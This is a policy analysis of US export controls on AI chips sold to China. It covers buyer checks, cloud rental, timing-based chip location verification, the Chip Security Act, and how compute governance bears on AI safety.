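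The present rules on know-your-customer (KYC) checks depend on what a seller knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape liability just because nobody told it the truth. BIS's guidance lists "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business or a configuration unsuited to the declared destination. A seller that sees one must look into it. Sellers must also not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods.

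Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. The reseller is liable, even if it is foreign. But BIS may struggle to collect a fine from a small company in China, and a criminal case would usually depend on extradition. To trace the chips, BIS would need company records and perhaps inspections. Both would require the foreign government's help, and China has little reason to help investigate purchases by its own nuclear weapons laboratory.

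Exporters now mostly collect details such as a buyer's address, date of incorporation and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald propose that for high-risk sales, the seller also find out who ultimately owns the buyer, who its directors are, where the chips will be and what they are for. The seller would compare the names with US blacklists, using commercial software that searches corporate records for hidden links. It would then send BIS a signed statement that it had resolved any red flags.

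Audits would test whether sellers had done these checks properly. BIS might require sellers to report every customer that bought more than a set number of restricted chips in a year. Its software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find customers that sellers had not reported. Avellar and Grunewald rate both the stricter checks and the audits as moderately effective, meaning that a sophisticated buyer could still get round them. They based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

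Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a simpler check, comparing a customer's stated use of chips with its line of business. This might have stopped some of the alleged smuggling, though they rate it less highly because a front company can invent a suitable business. Janford Realtor, an estate agency with no completed sales, apparently hadn't invented one, and public records might have been enough to make a seller ask why it wanted data-centre processors. Company-1 would have been harder to catch, since its executives and people inside Super Micro allegedly prepared the paperwork together.

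Checking Nvidia's direct customer would not have identified CAEP. That customer might have been a large, honest distributor with thousands of customers of its own, and researching its owners would not have shown that chips were reaching a laboratory in Mianyang. An audit triggered by purchases of restricted chips would not have covered the V100.

Extending the duty to every reseller would cover the sale to CAEP. Avellar and Grunewald define exporters to include companies that transfer goods within a foreign country, so their proposal could in principle apply to a Chinese shop. But CAEP's supplier already knew who its customer was, so more information would not have stopped the sale. A distributor would have to make each reseller report its sales, and cut off those that refused or lied.

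This would be more workable for data-centre servers than for graphics cards, as would Ian Stewart's proposal to bar distributors from selling to unknown end users. For graphics cards, it would mean recording the identity of every gamer who bought one and every later owner. Chinese shops would have strong commercial and political reasons to refuse, and the burden would fall mainly on people of no interest to BIS. Such record-keeping is hard to justify for chips that BIS considers too weak to restrict for ordinary Chinese buyers.

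### Customers who rent

Checks on chip buyers miss customers who rent access to chips, as Northwestern Polytechnical has done. Avellar and Grunewald note that, as of July 2026, the EAR did not directly regulate cloud access, although BIS could restrict it through conditions on chip export licences. The January 2026 policy on H200s does this, requiring safeguards against remote use by blacklisted organisations and military users. Those safeguards do not cover smuggled chips, or A800s that Nvidia lawfully sold to China before the rules changed in October 2023. The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies gives chip sellers another reason to ask cloud providers about their customers, but only above a high threshold.

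Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers could compare each customer's stated use with its line of business, and that auditors could check how much computing each customer receives. That amount is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed used and the number of seconds. If the university used eight H200s at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed for seven months, the total would be roughly 6 × 10²² operations. The largest AI training runs use thousands of times as much.

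An audit designed to find such training runs would therefore miss the university's contract. BIS could set a much lower threshold, but it would then receive reports on many ordinary businesses, and a customer could still divide its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information to detect this, as banks do to detect fraud. They also acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of computing power. When the customer is a weapons laboratory, its identity is a better warning sign than the amount of computing power it buys.

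### Approved buyers with empty offices

BIS may learn little about a buyer even when it reviews the buyer in advance. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that the offices at the addresses of two Chinese companies cleared to buy H200s were empty, and that receptionists there did not recognise the companies' names. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* relays these findings and reports that Liza Tobin, a former White House official responsible for China, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that buyers complied with their licences.

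One of the companies was New Matrix, which the Commerce Department had approved to build H200s into servers. Its registered address was in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, where reporters found a bare building with wires hanging in place of lights. The property managers had no record of the company. A Taiwanese summary of the investigation, *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), adds that New Matrix was about 17 months old and that corporate records connected its owners to a private equity fund the US had blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies linked to the fund.

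The US government has not confirmed this suspicion. A company can register at one address and work at another, and the reporting does not establish that New Matrix diverted any chips. But New Matrix was much easier to check than CAEP, because the buyer had given its name to BIS and the bureau could have found the link to the fund in corporate records before approving the sale. Ownership by a blacklisted fund would not automatically have barred New Matrix, because BIS has suspended its 50 percent ownership rule. It could still have been a reason to refuse the licence, or at least to visit the office first.

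## Locating chips, and controlling computing power for AI safety

Visiting a buyer's office before a sale does not show where the chips go afterwards. Several researchers and members of Congress therefore want the chips themselves to provide evidence of their location. This might reveal that a server went to China instead of Malaysia, but it would do little to keep chips from CAEP, whose suppliers were already in China. Location checks are also part of a larger plan that specialists call compute governance, which means using control over computing hardware to influence who can develop or run advanced AI.

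### How timing limits a chip's location

Transformer points out that GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls, and they are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by Brass and Aarne for a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends locating chips by timing their replies instead.

Advanced AI chips hold a cryptographic key, a secret number unique to each chip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and records how long the exchange took. Because each challenge is new, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

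Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a signal goes from a server to a chip and back in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 km of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore. A signal needs at least 19 milliseconds each way, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server in under 38 milliseconds is not in Shanghai. It could still be elsewhere in China. The island of Hainan is only about 2,000 km from Singapore, and ruling it out requires a reply within about 20 milliseconds.

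A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because cables seldom run straight and busy networks add delays. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might sometimes take 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Officials would therefore repeat the test, use the fastest reply and put servers close to the data centres they wanted to check. IAPS estimates that timing methods can place a device to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and conditions. That is often precise enough to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, though not to identify the building it is in.

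### What the checks would cost and catch

IAPS estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the same study, give under $1 million for developing the firmware (the software built into the chip), plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The higher figures are safer for planning. Even $12.5 million is less than 7 percent of what Congress gave BIS for fiscal 2024.

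Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen assessed the methods more fully in *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026. They judged each method by how accurate and secure it was, and by whether officials could repeat it and verify its results. Only timing tests and physical inspections passed. They then modelled more than 10 million scenarios. According to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, timing tests found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This simulated result depends on what the researchers assumed about smugglers, but it held across a very wide range of assumptions.

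CSET expects timing tests to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that the method's serious shortcomings have had too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, which they define as difficult to evade even for well-resourced, state-linked buyers. That rating looks too generous, since they also acknowledge that such buyers could distort the results.

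The test works only when a chip is switched on and connected to a network, so it gives no warning while the chip is in a shipping container or a warehouse. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret, which is hard to guarantee when the owner physically has the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising chips by small differences in their hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

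Even an imperfect test might have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme earlier, because the non-working replicas that inspectors counted could not have signed a challenge. If thousands of expensive servers had never responded, inspectors would have had good reason to open them. The buyer could have claimed that it had not installed the servers yet, so BIS would still have needed inspectors to follow up.

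### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software that can report a chip's location. In 2025 Nvidia presented it as an optional service for monitoring the health of a customer's chips, and stressed that its graphics processors have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. It lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

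Congress may soon make location checks compulsory for other exporters and customers too. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. According to the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, to show whether anyone has diverted them. It would have to do so within a year of the act becoming law. The department could choose timing tests or settle for periodic audits of the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. This is a fair objection, because smugglers who know the date of a visit can prepare for it.

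On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed attaching the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico calling this his first signal of support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The act was not yet law on 5 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

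In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. It adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, though locating chips is easier when customers cooperate than when they have something to hide.

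Nvidia has also demanded "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A feature that lets a government disable a chip remotely might let a hacker do so too. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, so a company could still add one. Nvidia's worry has some basis, since IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip if regulators could not verify its location. A timing test doesn't need a way to disable chips, and Congress could ban such features outright.

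Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. Chips do change hands and move between sites for legitimate reasons. CSET proposes making one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, however often it is resold, and having a certified third party run the servers. Nvidia would then also not have to police its own customers. Another objection is that smugglers could fool the checks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* replies that a large data centre would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips at once.

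### CAEP's chips would have passed

Even a perfect location check would not have stopped the sales that the Journal found, because it would have shown CAEP's V100s in China, where they were allowed to be. The Chip Security Act probably would not have required the V100s to report their location. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the Act as covering the classes of high-performance chips that BIS controls, which leaves out the V100.

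The H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical bought in October 2026 are a harder case. If smugglers brought them into China, a timing test might have detected this. If they came in under a licence, China was again a permitted location, and BIS would have had to notice a move from an approved buyer to a blacklisted one. A register of approved sites would help if the two buyers were in different cities. But measuring location precisely would require trusted servers inside China, which Beijing is unlikely to welcome, and no timing test can distinguish two users in the same building.

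### Why hardware looks easier to control

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost and send it abroad in seconds. Chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured and shipped, and two developers can't use the same capacity at once. Training the largest models also takes big buildings and a lot of electricity, which are difficult to hide. Regulators can also measure computing power fairly well, though they have no comparable way to measure the ideas behind an algorithm.

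The supply is also concentrated. CSIS notes that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made over 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips as of 2023. Control gets harder further down the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describe a network of smaller resellers spread around the world, like those that supplied CAEP.

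Hardware could also directly limit how many AI chips an owner can connect to one another, an approach discussed in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). A university could then use a few chips freely, but a company would need permission to link tens of thousands for a training run.

The same tools could help governments check an international agreement. Two countries might agree, for example, that nobody may train a model above a certain size without safety tests. A shared register would list each country's chips, timing tests would show whether the chips were in the declared data centres, and auditors would check computing use for training runs above the limit. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to try such methods before a treaty depends on them. IAPS adds that timing tests let owners prove claims about their chips without invasive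 monitoring, which should make the tests more acceptable to a rival government.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's heavy reliance on inspecting facilities, and it later began to consider a much wider range of evidence about each country. An AI treaty would face the same problem with unregistered chips, and smuggling makes it worse. China could not easily declare hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips without admitting how it got them, and some owners might not tell Beijing that they have them.

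### Dozens of chips and tens of thousands

CAEP's purchases are weak evidence against compute governance because the quantities were so small. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Assume, generously, that all 49 Nvidia chips in CAEP's 2020 tender were V100s and that they ran at 40 percent of their peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. The time needed for a training run of that size would be:

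10²⁶ ÷ (49 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,300 years.

A developer would need roughly 230,000 V100s to finish in 100 days, or 29,000 H200s running at the same share of peak speed. A government may be able to keep a determined laboratory from getting tens of thousands of chips even if it cannot keep it from getting dozens. A large order attracts more attention, needs a bigger site, and requires many more people to keep quiet.

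Controls on large quantities of chips cannot do much about dangers that need little computing power, which may include weapons development, as Avellar and Grunewald concede. Running an AI model that somebody else has already trained and released does not need a giant cluster.

The United States has also failed to keep large numbers of chips out of China. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into the country are equivalent to about 660,000 H100s. A single cluster of that size could complete the 10²⁶-operation run in under five days, but the chips are spread among many owners, and Tavenner compares the total to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Smuggling on that scale still weakens the case considerably. Export controls have made large clusters in China more expensive and harder to assemble, but not impossible.

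### Other ways round a limit on chips

A Chinese developer can also rent chips abroad. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). A location check would not flag those chips. But a rented chip is in some ways easier to control than a smuggled one, because the cloud provider can see how much a customer uses and cut the customer off. BIS's new rule on remote access makes use of this for large data centres.

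Distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, is harder to stop with hardware controls. It can save a good deal of computing power and experimentation. The developer still needs chips to train the new model and serve it to users, and somebody else has to build the stronger model first. Distillation therefore helps a follower catch up more than it helps anyone take the lead. To limit it, AI companies would have to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, which export officials cannot do.

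Better algorithms make any fixed threshold on computing power less effective over time. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, then after ten years a result that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²³. CAEP's 49 chips could perform that many in about 15 months. Supporters of controls can reply that developers with more chips benefit from better algorithms too, and so keep their lead. That is a good answer if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen is still dangerous when a rival has a better one. On this view, chip controls delay the danger, and governments have to use the delay to prepare defences.

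China could also make its own chips, which would not carry American location checks. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If true, this suggests that Huawei still wanted chips made in Taiwan and that front companies can defeat controls on manufacturing. The MATCH Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that Chinese chip factories need, and would give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls. This could delay Chinese production, but if China makes more of its own chips, American export controls can achieve less, and a future agreement would depend more on Chinese inspectors and manufacturers.

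### Safety and rivalry

Critics can fairly say that the United States designed these controls mainly to beat China. Scott told the hearing that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". The defence package would also bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. When lawmakers moved to add the three chip bills in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

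A policy can serve both purposes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, told the same hearing that the United States needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". If fewer developers had enough chips to train the most powerful models, there would also be fewer whose mistakes could do great harm, and a government with a comfortable lead might be more willing to slow down for safety tests.

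However, export controls do not limit what American companies build at home. If the most serious risks come from whoever is furthest ahead, restricting China leaves most of the danger in place. A lead may also encourage a government to keep developing more advanced AI, and controls that look like an attempt to hold China back could make Beijing less willing to accept inspections later. A treaty would require the United States to let foreign inspectors verify American chips too, which neither the Chip Security Act nor BIS's rules would require.
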